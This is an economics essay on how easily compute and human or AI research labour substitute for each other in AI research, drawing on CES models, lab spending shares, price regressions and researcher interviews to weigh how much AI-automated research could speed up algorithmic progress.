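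Estimates of how easily one input can substitute for another tend to be higher over longer periods. One explanation, from the economist Charles Jones, is that firms need time to develop production methods that suit a new mix of inputs. Davidson suggests that fast-thinking AIs could reorganise research in days or weeks. They might, but someone also has to try out the new way of doing research, and if that takes experiments, faster thinking doesn't remove the wait. He also mentions a limiting case in which AIs replace experiments entirely by working through the arithmetic of neural networks in their own reasoning, though he doesn't think this is practical. It also wouldn't save compute, since the AIs themselves run on chips and would surely use more compute than the experiment.

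Economic estimates also count workers without adjusting for how smart or fast they are. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one instead of the median one. If we start from a staff of median researchers, that speedup already exceeds the ceiling of 5.7 at $\rho = -0.4$. So if the guess is right, either $\rho$ is above $-0.4$ or better researchers learn more from each experiment. The second seems very likely to be part of the explanation, but in the equation it acts like a larger $K$, which raises the ceiling without changing $\rho$.

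The same goes for his point that better algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a lab can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. $K$ in the equation then becomes $AK$, and the ceiling rises with every improvement the lab finds.

His last argument is that a lab needs only one good route to progress. If large experiments are the bottleneck, it can work on better data or on scaffolding (the software that lets a model use tools and carry out long tasks). This is a good reason to expect more substitution across a whole lab than within any single line of research, as long as the routes that don't depend on large experiments keep producing gains.

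In the table, the pace at $\rho = 0$ is already three times the pace at $\rho = -0.2$ when labour has grown a thousandfold. Davidson therefore goes too far in concluding that any $\rho$ between -0.2 and 0 gives much the same forecast until labour has grown by about five orders of magnitude.

### Counting near-frontier experiments

A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that history already provides a kind of test of whether compute and research labour can substitute for each other. In the 13 years since AlexNet, the image-recognition network that started the deep learning boom, compute for AI experiments grew by about eight orders of magnitude, while research labour grew by three or four. If the two were poor substitutes, labour should have become a hard bottleneck, and it hasn't.

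The CES formula shows how strong this objection is. If both inputs mattered equally at the start and the ratio of compute to labour then rose 100,000-fold, at $\rho = -0.4$ 1% more compute would now add only 0.01% to research effort. A cost-minimising lab would therefore spend about 1% of its research budget on compute. At $\rho = -0.2$ the share would be 9% (own calculation). Shares this low are hard to believe, given how hard labs compete for chips. If both inputs instead matter equally today, extra researchers in AlexNet's time would have been almost useless, which is also hard to believe. Davidson found the argument fairly compelling and moved further towards values above -0.2 for this version of the model.

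He answered that the relevant input might not be compute at all, but the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest training run. Whitfill and Wu had written this version down formally:

$$E = x\,\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{K_{\text{train}}}$$

$K_{\text{res}}$ is research compute and $K_{\text{train}}$ is the compute used for frontier training. The factor $x$ measures how far researchers can extrapolate. If a trial at a thousandth of the frontier scale is informative enough, $x$ is 1,000. $E$ replaces $K$ in the production function. Better algorithms don't raise $E$, because they make trials and frontier training more efficient by the same proportion. More chips don't raise it either if the lab divides them between research and training in the same way as before.

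Counting near-frontier experiments instead of raw compute avoids the objection about eight orders of magnitude. Davidson guessed that the number of these experiments has fallen slightly over the past decade, while effective research labour has grown perhaps tenfold. In that case, even at $\rho = -0.4$, 1% more labour would still add 0.28% to research effort, down from 0.5% (own calculation). Experiments would be a tighter constraint than before, but labour would still be worth paying for, which roughly matches how labs behave. Whitfill and Wu's regressions also suggest that labour and experiments are strong complements in this version, but that labour and compute are easily substituted in the version with raw compute.

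However, as Davidson noted in the original post, if near-frontier experiments were the bottleneck and had become scarcer, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. Another commenter replied that a single lab could have kept the number of these experiments constant by spending half as much on trials as on the main run every year. The research equation can be used to quantify the problem. Suppose efficiency tripled every year for ten years while near-frontier experiments stayed flat and labour grew tenfold. Even under Cobb-Douglas, research effort would have grown only 3.2-fold, and progress could have kept its pace only if $r$ were about 9.5. If raw compute growing 3.5-fold a year replaced $E$, $r$ would have to be about 1.5, much closer to the published estimates (own calculation).

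That comparison overstates the problem somewhat because, as Gundlach and colleagues argue, part of the efficiency growth came from larger training runs rather than new research. But even if research produced only half of the growth in logarithmic terms, $r$ would have to be almost 5.

Barnett's catalogue provides a more direct test. The compute behind new methods grew 2.53-fold a year (95% interval 1.86 to 3.38), excluding methods that needed almost no training. The training budgets of notable models grew 4.1-fold a year, according to an estimate that Gundlach and colleagues cite. The experiments behind successful methods therefore shrank relative to the largest runs by about elevenfold every five years, and by more than twofold even at the top of the interval (own calculation). If researchers had needed experiments at a constant fraction of frontier scale, the two would have grown at the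 same rate. But the experiments did grow in absolute terms, so it isn't clear that a fixed stock of compute would be enough either. The data are consistent with an $x$ that rises as researchers learn to extrapolate further.

Barnett found that half of the 36 methods would have been possible with no more compute than it took to train GPT-2, or with eight H100s. These figures come from the papers that introduced each method, so they leave out failed experiments and most of the later checks that a method still helps in large models, which is where near-frontier experiments would appear.

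### Which advances needed large compute

Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, argues that small trials miss the improvements that matter most. He and his colleagues at the University of Chicago reviewed several families of language models and sorted their methods into compute-independent ones, which help at every scale, and compute-dependent ones, which help little or even do harm until the model is large.

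The preprint *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested some algorithmic methods on a version of GPT-2 with about 165 million parameters and measured how much compute each one saved in reaching the same loss. Three compute-independent methods were together worth about 3.5 times the compute: layer normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside the network in a workable range; rotary position embeddings, which encode word order; and FlashAttention, which speeds up the attention step. Josephson, drawing on this preprint, gives gains of 10- to 50-fold or more for compute-dependent methods such as the transformer itself, and he thinks they account for perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. The preprint concludes that export controls on chips may slow AI progress but can't fully prevent it.

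The 3.5 figure comes from the team's own experiments, while the 10 to 50 range comes from the literature. The team ran all its tests at one small scale, so the results can't show how any method's value changes with size.

A deeper difficulty with using this as evidence of a bottleneck is that a method can be most valuable in large models and still show its promise in small ones, as the transformer did. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original 2017 paper used $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP, about what one H100 running at full rate does in half a day. In small runs by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer was already ahead of the older design, and its lead grew with compute. A researcher with very few chips could have seen both the lead and its growth.

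Josephson's example of a compute-dependent method is multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a model needs for its attention step. When Noam Shazeer proposed it in 2019, memory was not a serious constraint in the models he tested, so the benefit was not obvious. But researchers can calculate how much memory it saves in a large model without training one. They need a trial at scale only to learn whether it hurts the model's quality.

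In reply to Davidson, Josephson suggests that "small" experiments now use much more compute than they used to. A leading lab can run a trial on a hundred H100s for a month, using about 6,000 times the compute in the transformer paper (own calculation). Trials of that size may be enough to identify a compute-dependent method without a frontier run. If so, the relevant input is somewhere between raw compute and near-frontier experiments, and labs with more chips keep an advantage in research as well as in training.

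### Making small experiments more reliable

Some small experiments may give misleading results because they are poorly tuned, a problem that Lourie and colleagues also blame for unreliable scaling laws. Small models are much more sensitive than large ones to settings such as the learning rate. At 4 million parameters, 7.9% of randomly chosen settings came within 0.1 bits per character of the best result, compared with 28.1% at 134 million. A lab that tries a handful of settings on a small model may therefore reject a good idea because it happened to choose bad settings.

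Tuning small models thoroughly takes little compute. If data grows in proportion to parameters, one run with a billion parameters takes as much compute as 64 runs with 134 million, or about 65,000 runs with 4 million. The field needed nearly three years and a theoretical analysis to settle on normalising the numbers in a transformer before each main step of the network rather than after it. Lourie and colleagues reached the same answer by comparing the two designs at three sizes, with 128 to 512 settings each, using less compute than five runs with a billion parameters (own calculation).

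Lourie and colleagues knew the answer in advance, however, and interpreting the result took some judgement. The scaling laws predicted that normalising before each step would remain better if both designs shared one estimate of the lowest possible loss, but that normalising after would eventually do better, at sizes beyond those tested, if each design had its own estimate. Small runs give a very poor estimate of that lowest loss, and the error grows with the distance of the extrapolation. Lourie and colleagues recommend comparing scaling laws close to the data and also considering other signs, such as how hard each design is to tune.

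Labour could plausibly replace large experiments if AI systems working as researchers designed and checked thousands of tiny runs, which people would find too tedious. But this method works only for changes to the model, with the training text held fixed. When the text changes, the same loss no longer implies the same capabilities, so a small run's loss stops being a good guide. Since Patel and Han found that better data had contributed more than better model recipes, the method excludes a large part of the research that labs would want to speed up.

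### What AI researchers expect

The five interviews in Forethought's report took place in March 2024. The interviewers described a company in which 30 AI copies replace each employee. Each copy has the employee's skills and thinks 30 times as fast, so cognitive labour rises 900-fold. Compute for experiments and training keeps growing as it had in recent years, and the copies run on additional chips. The researchers first said how long a project of their own that had taken at least a month would take in this company, and what would delay it. They then estimated how quickly the company would make 3, 10 and 30 years of normal progress.

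According to the report's summary, progress might be 2 to 20 times as fast, with compute for experiments as the main bottleneck. The individual answers, converted here into multiples of the normal pace, varied widely.

| Researcher | Overall pace of progress | Speedup of experiments from using smaller scales |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 (3 years' worth), 2 to 2.5 (10 years), 3 (30 years) | 5% |
| 2 | 3.3 (5 years) | More than from removing all bugs, which would give 1.5- to 2-fold |
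| 3 | 20 (60 years) | 10-fold |
| 4 | 10 (3 years), 2.5 to 3.3 (10 years) | "Massively" faster |
| 5 | 3 (3 years), 5 to 10 (10 years) | 15 to 20% |

The researchers also disagreed about whether the advantage would grow or shrink over time. Researcher 4 expected a fast start and then a slowdown, which would happen if the easy improvements ran out first. Researchers 1 and 5 expected the opposite.

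With 900 times the labour and fixed compute, the CES formula with equal weights gives a speedup of 4.8 times at $\rho = -0.4$, 10 times at $\rho = -0.2$ and 30 times under Cobb-Douglas. A threefold speedup implies an elasticity of about 0.62, and a 20-fold speedup about 0.93 (own calculation). The interviews are therefore compatible with Epoch AI's borrowed figure and with most of Davidson's range, but they don't support his view that a maximum speed below 10 is implausible. The comparison is loose, because compute in the scenario keeps growing and the formula assumes that the value of labour rises in proportion to its quantity. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 rather than 1, a threefold speedup implies an elasticity of about 0.81.

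The interviewers found the five people through their own contacts, and the report describes them as most representative of researchers who expect fast progress. Because the sample is so small and selective, their examples are more useful than their numbers. One pointed out that reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's ratings of its answers, works with GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not improve GPT-1 or GPT-2. A small model that can't yet produce good answers gives the method little to reinforce, so testing it on one wouldn't show how well it works on a large model, even with careful tuning and analysis.

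## Estimating the research mix from spending, wages and prices

The researchers Forethought interviewed expected speedups of 1.5-fold to 20-fold if labour became abundant. Economists tend to trust spending data more than such opinions. A lab that buys chips instead of hiring presumably expects more per dollar from chips, so its accounts contain some evidence about how much each input matters. The lab's response to changes in wages and chip prices is evidence about how easily it can substitute between labour and chips.

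### What a spending share measures

Suppose a lab spends two thirds of its research budget on compute and one third on staff. Adding 1% more compute then costs 0.67% of the budget, and adding 1% more staff costs 0.33%. If the lab has minimised its costs, the last dollar spent on compute adds as much research effort as the last dollar spent on staff, so the extra compute must raise effort by twice as much as the extra staff. With constant returns to scale, 1% more of both raises effort by 1%, so the extra compute alone raises it by 0.67% and the extra staff alone by 0.33%.

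Cunningham and colleagues prove this for any number of inputs. A lab buys quantities $X_i$ at prices $p_i$ to reach a given research effort $R$ as cheaply as possible. At the minimum, $p_i = \mu\,\partial R/\partial X_i$, where $\mu$ is the cost of one more unit of effort, so spending on input $i$ is $\mu X_i\,\partial R/\partial X_i$. With constant returns, the marginal products times the quantities add up to $R$, which makes total spending $\mu R$. Dividing spending on the input by total spending gives its share:

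$$S_i = \frac{X_i}{R}\,\frac{\partial R}{\partial X_i}$$

The right-hand side is the input's output elasticity, the percentage by which effort rises with 1% more of that input. (This is a different quantity from the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$.)

Constant returns are a harmless assumption here, because $R$ has no natural unit and the exponent $\lambda$ in the research equation absorbs any diminishing returns. Cost minimisation is a much stronger assumption, because a lab's spending shares reflect what it believes about marginal products, and those beliefs may be wrong.

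### The returns to research at OpenAI

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill applied this method in 2025, using figures for OpenAI from 2022 onwards. They wanted to know the returns to research, the ratio $\lambda/\beta$ from the research equation. When algorithmic efficiency grows at a constant rate, this ratio equals the growth of efficiency divided by the growth of research effort. Effort grows at the average rate of its inputs, weighted by their output elasticities, so

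$$\frac{\lambda}{\beta} = \frac{g_A}{\varepsilon_K g_K + (1-\varepsilon_K)g_L}$$

| Quantity | Value | Per year | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth of compute, $g_K$ | 1.3 | 3.7-fold | OpenAI's compute spending |
| Growth of staff, $g_L$ | 0.85 | 2.3-fold | OpenAI's headcount |
| Growth of efficiency, $g_A$ | 1.1 | 3-fold | Studies of training efficiency |
| Output elasticity of compute, $\varepsilon_K$ | 0.67 | – | Compute's share of research spending |

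The growth rates are in natural logarithms. Research effort grew by about 1.15 a year, or a factor of 3.2, which implies returns to research of about 0.96 (own calculation).

Ho and Whitfill's compute share of 0.67 is the average of two estimates. OpenAI's 2024 budget had \$700 million for salaries and \$1 billion for research compute, which makes compute 59% of the total. Counting only research staff, adding their equity and using a broader definition of research spending gives about 75%. The choice of share has little effect on the returns to research, which are 0.99 at 59% and 0.93 at 75% (own calculation), because compute and staff grew at fairly similar rates.

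Compute's share matters far more if only one input grows. Suppose AI systems take over the research and the number of AI researchers rises in step with efficiency, but experimental compute stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill show that under Cobb-Douglas, progress feeds on itself only if $(1-\varepsilon_K)\lambda/\beta$ is above 1. At their central compute share it is 0.32. At 59% it is 0.40 and at 75% it is 0.23 (own calculation). Their estimates of the returns to research based on counts of published papers have medians above 1, but multiplying by $1-\varepsilon_K$ brings all of those below 1 too.

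The growth rate of 1.3 is based on spending, but a dollar buys more compute every year. If it bought 30% more each year and the figure is not already adjusted for this, compute grew by 1.56 and the estimated returns fall to 0.83 (own calculation). Cunningham and colleagues note that no ready-made price index suits AI research, since compute prices fall quickly and wages don't. The estimate also leaves out universities, whose ideas OpenAI uses and whose staff and compute have probably grown more slowly. Including them would lower the growth of inputs and raise the estimated returns.

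### Why a share does not reveal σ

The division by three relies on Cobb-Douglas, and nothing in OpenAI's budget supports that choice over another. With a CES function, compute's share of spending is

$$S_K = \frac{\gamma K^{\rho}}{\gamma K^{\rho}+(1-\gamma)L^{\rho}}$$

One observed share cannot determine both $\gamma$ and $\rho$. If inputs are measured in units of today's quantities, so that $K = L = 1$, the share equals $\gamma$ for any value of $\rho$. A lab that spends two thirds on compute and then gets ten times the labour would increase its research effort 1.4-fold at $\sigma = 0.5$, 2.2-fold under Cobb-Douglas and 3-fold at $\sigma = 2$. With a thousand times the labour, the increases would be 1.5-fold, 10-fold and 126-fold (own calculation). The same spending share is consistent with all of these outcomes, because it measures the slope of the production function only at the lab's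 current input mix, while $\sigma$ determines how that slope changes as the mix changes.

### How labs divide their spending

Even the slope depends on what counts as research. Besides the \$1 billion for research compute, OpenAI reportedly spent \$3 billion on training compute in 2024. A commenter on an early version of the study by Whitfill and Wu calculated that the \$3 billion would pay for about 50 models the size of GPT-4, and suspected that much of the "training" was experiments. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* supports this suspicion. Based on media reports, it finds that most of OpenAI's compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than to training released models or serving customers. Cunningham and colleagues cite the underlying estimate that final training runs took only 10% of research and development compute.

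If 90% of the \$4 billion was experimental compute and labour is counted as salaries alone, compute's share rises to 84% and the output elasticity of labour falls from 0.33 to 0.16. But if salaries are only 40% of what staff receive, as Whitfill and Wu assume, counting total compensation brings the compute share back down to 67% (own calculation). Ho and Whitfill's figure may well be about right, but plausible accounting choices can halve the estimated contribution of labour.

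Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, found a similar pattern at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), after both went public. Before a final training run, a company uses compute for trials at various scales, for generating synthetic data and for models it never releases. Epoch AI notes that the two companies still spend much more on experiments than on final runs, even though they can learn from the leading labs' methods.

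Company-wide spending figures give a rough check on compute's share of research spending. Epoch AI puts Anthropic's total spending in 2025 at \$9.7 billion, including \$4.1 billion for training models, but cannot separate staff costs. Awesome Capital's *Compute costs more than talent in AI* (2026), which reproduces Epoch AI's estimates, gives \$6.8 billion for compute of all kinds, leaving \$2.9 billion for everything else. Even if all of that went to research staff, compute would make up 59% of research spending (own calculation, treating the whole \$4.1 billion as compute). At Z.ai, compute for research and training took 58% of total spending in the first half of 2025, so its share of research spending must be at least as high. Both minimums are close to the lower end of Ho and Whitfill's range.

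These shares may already be out of date. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed to spending about \$50 billion on compute in 2026, including compute for serving customers. That is roughly three times its 2025 budget. If spending on research compute also tripled and staff costs doubled, a compute share of two thirds would rise to three quarters within a year.

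AI labour complicates the estimate further. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that internal coding inference's share of its research compute had risen 100-fold in six months. Once the growth of research compute itself is included, this implies that coding inference grew at a rate of about 10 a year in logarithms. At that rate, AI labour adds 0.01 to the growth of research effort if it accounts for 0.1% of research spending, and about 1 if it accounts for 10%, which is nearly as much as Ho and Whitfill calculate for compute and staff together (own calculation). Such growth can't last, but while it does, the result depends almost entirely on AI labour's share of research spending. OpenAI has not published that share, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on it from any lab.

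They also use inference's share of research spending to estimate how much research gains from *better* AI. In their model, effective AI labour is inference compute multiplied by capability raised to a power, which older studies suggest is between 0.15 and 0.3. A 1% rise in capability raises research effort by a percentage equal to that power times inference's share. For AI progress to keep accelerating without more staff or chips, this percentage has to exceed about 0.15%. Even with a power of 0.3, inference would have to take at least half of research spending (own calculation).

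Cunningham and colleagues found hardly any estimates of spending on data and suggest building them from the revenues of suppliers such as Surge AI and Scale AI. Anthropic reportedly discussed spending over \$1 billion a year on reinforcement learning environments, but that figure covers only one kind of data at one company. Leaving data out makes the shares of both compute and staff look too large, by an unknown amount.

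### Earlier estimates

Before labs' budgets became known, Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson (2022), in *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D*, estimated output elasticities directly from research results. They measured how far each of 151 computer-vision models published between 2012 and 2021 improved on the models it built on, and related that improvement to the compute used and the quality of the research team (its human capital). They scored team quality with a neural network trained on the publication records of machine-learning researchers. With 1% more compute, progress was 0.11 to 0.14% faster in image classification and about 0.25% faster in object detection. With 1% more human capital, progress was 0.25 to 0.35% faster.

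Besiroglu and colleagues then used the cost-share argument to calculate from these elasticities that a lab should spend 29 to 44% of its research budget on compute. In most American science and engineering, less than 20% goes to equipment. The leading AI labs now spend a larger share on compute than this calculation implies. This may be because compute became cheaper and $\sigma$ is above 1, or because frontier language models need more compute per researcher than academic computer vision did.

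They also estimated $\sigma$ and found values tightly clustered around 1, and slightly above 1 for the tasks with the most data. This gives some support to Cobb-Douglas, though their approximation is accurate only when $\sigma$ is near 1. The sample also consists of published models, most of which improved on something, and each compute figure covers only the model's training, not the failed experiments before it.

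In *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) use national accounts to set compute's exponent at 0.2, because payroll is about 80% of the value that American research and development firms add. A Cobb-Douglas function with this exponent roughly tracks five decades of AI papers and patents, which doubled about every ten years while computing power doubled about every two. They find it noteworthy that 0.2 is similar to scaling-law exponents, which they put at 0.05 to 0.15.

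The similarity is probably a coincidence. A scaling law describes how one kind of model improves as its training run grows, with the method held fixed. The exponent in the production function describes how a whole field's output responds to all its computing power, including what is used to search for new methods. Douglas and Verstyuk doubt that the two have to agree. Their 0.2 also comes from an industry much broader than AI. On their index, machine-learning benchmarks improved far faster than papers and patents, doubling every 2.5 to 3 years. The choice between 0.2 and 0.67 is important for a frontier lab. With ten times the labour and no new chips, Cobb-Douglas gives 6.3 times the research effort at an exponent of 0.2 and about 2.1 times at 0.67 (own calculation).

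### Estimating σ from price changes

Measuring $\sigma$ requires seeing how labs respond when one input becomes cheaper. Whitfill and Wu start from a lab that has already decided how much research to do and only has to choose the cheapest mix of research compute $K$ and human labour $H$. This lets them ignore its decisions about training and serving models. With $r$ as the price of compute and $w$ as the cost of a researcher, the conditions for the lowest cost are

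$$r = \mu\gamma\left(\frac{F}{K}\right)^{1/\sigma}, \qquad w = \mu(1-\gamma)\left(\frac{F}{H}\right)^{1/\sigma}$$

Dividing the condition for $w$ by the one for $r$ removes $\mu$ and $F$. Solving for $K/H$ and taking logarithms gives $\ln(K/H) = \sigma\ln(w/r) + \text{constant}$, the price equation used earlier to explain constant ratios. Plotting $\ln(K/H)$ against $\ln(w/r)$ therefore gives a line with slope $\sigma$. When compute gets cheaper, its share of spending rises if $\sigma$ is above 1 and falls if $\sigma$ is below 1.

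Whitfill and Wu assembled data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek for 2014 to 2024. They report 27 observations, each covering one firm in one year, although the years they list for the four firms add up to 25. Headcounts come from a commercial database that doesn't distinguish researchers from other staff. The best wage figures come from the financial statements of DeepMind and of OpenAI in its nonprofit years. Whitfill and Wu filled the gaps with data from job advertisements, visa records and salary websites. For the price of compute, they used the rental rates of the chips each firm was probably using. They assumed that AI contributed no research labour before 2025.

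They estimated the equation twice, with a separate constant for each firm. The first version uses raw research compute as the input, and the second uses the number of experiments a lab can run at close to the size of its largest model.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 (0.66) | -0.10 (0.42) |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.63) | -0.77 (0.57) |
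| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | -0.13 (0.42) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.81) | -0.01 (0.42) |
| Different compute prices | 0.89 (0.12) | -0.13 (0.16) |
| Local wages as instrument | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors, which include an allowance for poor data except in the last row. An elasticity of substitution can't be negative in this model, so Whitfill and Wu interpret -0.10 as zero, which means fixed proportions. Depending on the estimate, the same firms in the same years appear to substitute compute for labour either very easily or not at all.

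Whitfill and Wu describe the checks as qualitatively similar to the main results, which is fair for near-frontier experiments but too generous for raw compute. Calculating compute prices differently lowers the raw-compute estimate of $\sigma$ from 2.58 to 0.89, below 1 but statistically indistinguishable from it. The estimate for 2020 onwards is also compatible with 1, so the raw-compute data don't rule out Cobb-Douglas.

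If researchers learn to make better use of compute, both their pay and the compute per researcher may rise, which would look like a response to prices in the regression. For the last row, Whitfill and Wu therefore used only the part of the price variation that follows local wages for skilled workers. The results barely changed, though local wages predict relative prices much less well in the second version.

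### The missing data on experiments

The larger difficulty is the assumption that research compute is always one third of training compute, which Whitfill and Wu made for lack of yearly figures. For near-frontier experiments, their equation is

$$\ln\left(\frac{K_{\text{res}}}{H}\right) = c + \sigma\ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + (1-\sigma)\ln K_{\text{train}}$$

where $c$ is a constant. Since $K_{\text{res}}$ is $K_{\text{train}}/3$, training compute appears on both sides. Once the regression controls for it, the only thing left to explain on the left is headcount. The estimate of -0.10 therefore means that, at a given level of training compute, headcount hardly varied with relative prices. It can't contain any information about how labs adjust the number of experiments, because $K_{\text{res}}/K_{\text{train}}$ is one third in every row. The near-perfect fit ($R^2$ of 0.98) is unimpressive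 for the same reason.

Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" because the assumption holds the number of experiments constant. The equation also gives a second estimate of $\sigma$, since the coefficient on training compute should equal $1-\sigma$, but they don't report that coefficient. If the number of experiments is constant, the model implies that headcount grows in proportion to the cost of a frontier run relative to a researcher's pay, raised to the power $\sigma$. Suppose that each year training compute quadruples, researchers become 40% more expensive relative to compute, and staff doubles. The relative cost of a frontier run then rises 2.9-fold a year, which implies a $\sigma$ of about 0.66 (own calculation). These growth rates are only illustrative, but they show that the two coefficients could give very different estimates of $\sigma$.

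The paper does not choose between the versions, but it does offer one argument against raw compute. If that version were correct, adding training compute as a control shouldn't change the estimate of $\sigma$, and it does. This is weak evidence when the dependent variable is built from training compute. Anything that leads a firm to use more compute in a given year raises both the dependent variable and the control, so the estimate would probably change even if the raw-compute version were correct.

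The assumption also affects the result of 2.58, which actually measures training compute per employee. A commenter calculated that the method gives OpenAI about \$30 million of research compute over 2023 and 2024, although the company spent at least \$1 billion in 2024 alone. Whitfill replied that a constant error shifts the fitted line without changing its slope. That is correct, but the estimate also requires the ratio of research to training compute to be unrelated to prices. If the ratio rose as chips became cheaper, the true $\sigma$ would be higher than estimated, and if it fell, the true $\sigma$ would be lower.

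Better algorithms create a further bias. If they let a lab run the same experiment with less compute, experiments became cheaper faster than chips did. With steady growth rates, the corrected $\sigma$ is a weighted average of 2.58 and 1, where the weight on 2.58 is the growth rate of relative prices and the weight on 1 is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency. If researchers became 40% more expensive relative to compute each year and efficiency doubled every eight months, $\sigma$ would be about 1.4 (own calculation). The version with near-frontier experiments doesn't need this correction, because the effect of better algorithms cancels out.

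### When labs can't buy the mix they want

Spending shares and price regressions both assume that a lab can buy as much of each input as it wants at the going price. Another commenter, who doubted this, guessed that Anthropic would get 1.5 times the output from doubling its researchers but only 1.18 times from doubling its chips. Labour's output elasticity would then be about 2.4 times that of compute, and a cost-minimising lab would spend 2.4 times as much on staff as on compute. OpenAI's 2024 budget for salaries was only 0.7 times its budget for research compute. The guess may be wrong, but the gap could also mean that spending shares don't measure marginal products.

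Whitfill acknowledged that the cost of an input might not equal its price times its quantity. A lab that doubles its staff in a year has to find, train and organise the new people, and salaries leave out most of that cost. Large buyers of chips get discounts that rental prices don't reflect. If hiring is the tighter constraint, another researcher is worth more than their pay, and labour's share of spending understates its importance. If chips are harder to get, compute's share understates its importance instead. A constant gap between cost and price would not change the regression's slope. But Whitfill suggested that the costs of rapid hiring may have mattered mainly from 2021 to 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic were expanding fastest. In that case, the estimate of $\sigma$ would partly reflect those hiring costs.

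## Why the proportions are hard to identify

Better accounts from the labs would make the price regressions more accurate, but even perfect data would not determine the elasticity of substitution, $\sigma$. Diamond, McFadden and Rodriguez (1978), in *Measurement of the elasticity of factor substitution and bias of technical change*, proved that a single history of inputs, prices and output is compatible with any elasticity unless the economist makes further assumptions. Firms change their methods as well as their input mix, and technical progress can be biased, meaning that it makes one input more valuable relative to another at an unchanged mix. Biased progress can produce the same data as a different $\sigma$.

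### One history, many elasticities

When compute becomes more plentiful relative to researchers, the marginal product of a researcher rises relative to that of compute. New methods can shift this ratio too, even if the mix stays the same. Write $B$ for the yearly shift due to methods alone:

$$\frac{d\ln(F_L/F_K)}{dt} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\,\frac{d\ln(K/L)}{dt} + B$$

In a lab that minimises its costs, the left side equals the growth of researchers' pay relative to the price of compute, which an outsider could in principle observe. The growth of compute per researcher, $K/L$, is also observable. That leaves one equation with two unknowns, $\sigma$ and $B$. Each additional year of data adds another equation but also another unknown value of $B$. Output data don't help, because they measure the combined effect of all the improvements, not which input they favoured. In *Are Factor Biases and Substitution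 Identifiable?*, Stewart and Li quote the 1978 conclusion that a different production function, with "an arbitrary elasticity or bias at the observed points", could have produced the same history.

The CES function makes this concrete. Let $a_K$ be the productivity of a unit of research compute and $a_L$ that of a researcher, so that the effective inputs are $a_K K$ and $a_L L$. The ratio of spending on compute to spending on staff is then

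$$\frac{rK}{wL} = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\left(\frac{a_K K}{a_L L}\right)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}$$

At the growth rates Ho and Whitfill used for OpenAI, compute per researcher rises by 0.45 log points, or 57%, a year. Suppose, purely for illustration, that cost shares stay constant. This could be because the exponent is zero, which means $\sigma = 1$. It could also be because the ratio of researchers' productivity to compute's productivity grows 57% a year, which keeps the bracket constant. In that case, every other $\sigma$ fits equally well.

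These explanations fit the same historical record but lead to different forecasts. Suppose compute starts at two thirds of research spending, compute per researcher then stops growing for five years, and researchers' productivity keeps rising 57% a year relative to that of compute (own calculation).

| Elasticity of substitution | Productivity gap that fits the history | Compute's cost share after five years |
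|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 57% a year | 95% |
| 0.8 | 57% a year | 78% |
| 1 | Any | 67% |
| 2 | 57% a year | 39% |

An input's cost share equals its output elasticity, so 1% more chips would then add 0.95% to research effort in the first case and 0.39% in the last, even though the two labs' accounts would have looked the same beforehand.

The ambiguity also affects other estimates. Ho and Whitfill's figures imply returns to research of about 0.96 if neither input becomes more productive. If researchers' productivity grows by 57% a year and the productivity of compute stays constant, research effort grows faster for the same staff and chips, and the implied returns fall to about 0.85 (own calculation).

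Coding assistants make researchers more productive, which makes a gap of 57% more plausible, but better algorithms also let each chip run more experiments, which makes it less plausible. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year and all of that gain also applies to trial runs, researchers' productivity would have to grow 4.7-fold a year to keep the shares constant at any $\sigma$ other than 1 (own calculation). That seems far too much for most of the past decade. Arguments of this kind are compatible with the theorem, but they need evidence from outside the history of inputs, prices and output.

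### Assumptions that restore an answer

Economists often deal with this problem by assuming that progress is neutral, meaning that it has no bias. Doraszelski and Jaumandreu (2018) note in *Measuring the Bias of Technological Change* that most estimates of the elasticity have relied on this assumption. The assumption tends to push the estimate towards 1, as León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman show in *Production technology estimates and balanced growth*. If capital per worker rises while income shares hardly move, only an elasticity near 1 can fit the data once bias is ruled out. Oberfield and Raval (2014) report in *Micro Data and Macro Technology* that an early US study that assumed neutral progress found an elasticity of 1, while later ones that allowed for bias found 0.5 to 0.9. An estimate near 1 is therefore weak evidence for Cobb-Douglas if it assumes neutral progress.

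A milder assumption is that the bias is steady. Solving the spending equation for the input mix gives

$$\ln\left(\frac{K}{L}\right) = \text{constant} + \sigma\ln\left(\frac{w}{r}\right) + (1-\sigma)\ln\left(\frac{a_L}{a_K}\right)$$

If the productivity gap grows at a constant rate, the last term is a straight line in time, and $\sigma$ can be estimated from how the input mix responds when prices depart from their trend. León-Ledesma, McAdam and Willman (2010), in *Identifying the Elasticity of Substitution with Biased Technical Change*, tested how well this works on simulated data with a known elasticity. Estimating the production function together with the conditions for the firm's choice of inputs worked better than estimating any single equation. Normalisation, which measures every variable relative to a baseline date so that the weight $\gamma$ equals capital's share of income at that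 date, improved the estimates further. The researchers concluded that both $\sigma$ and the bias in technical change can be recovered under the right conditions, contrary to what most economists believed.

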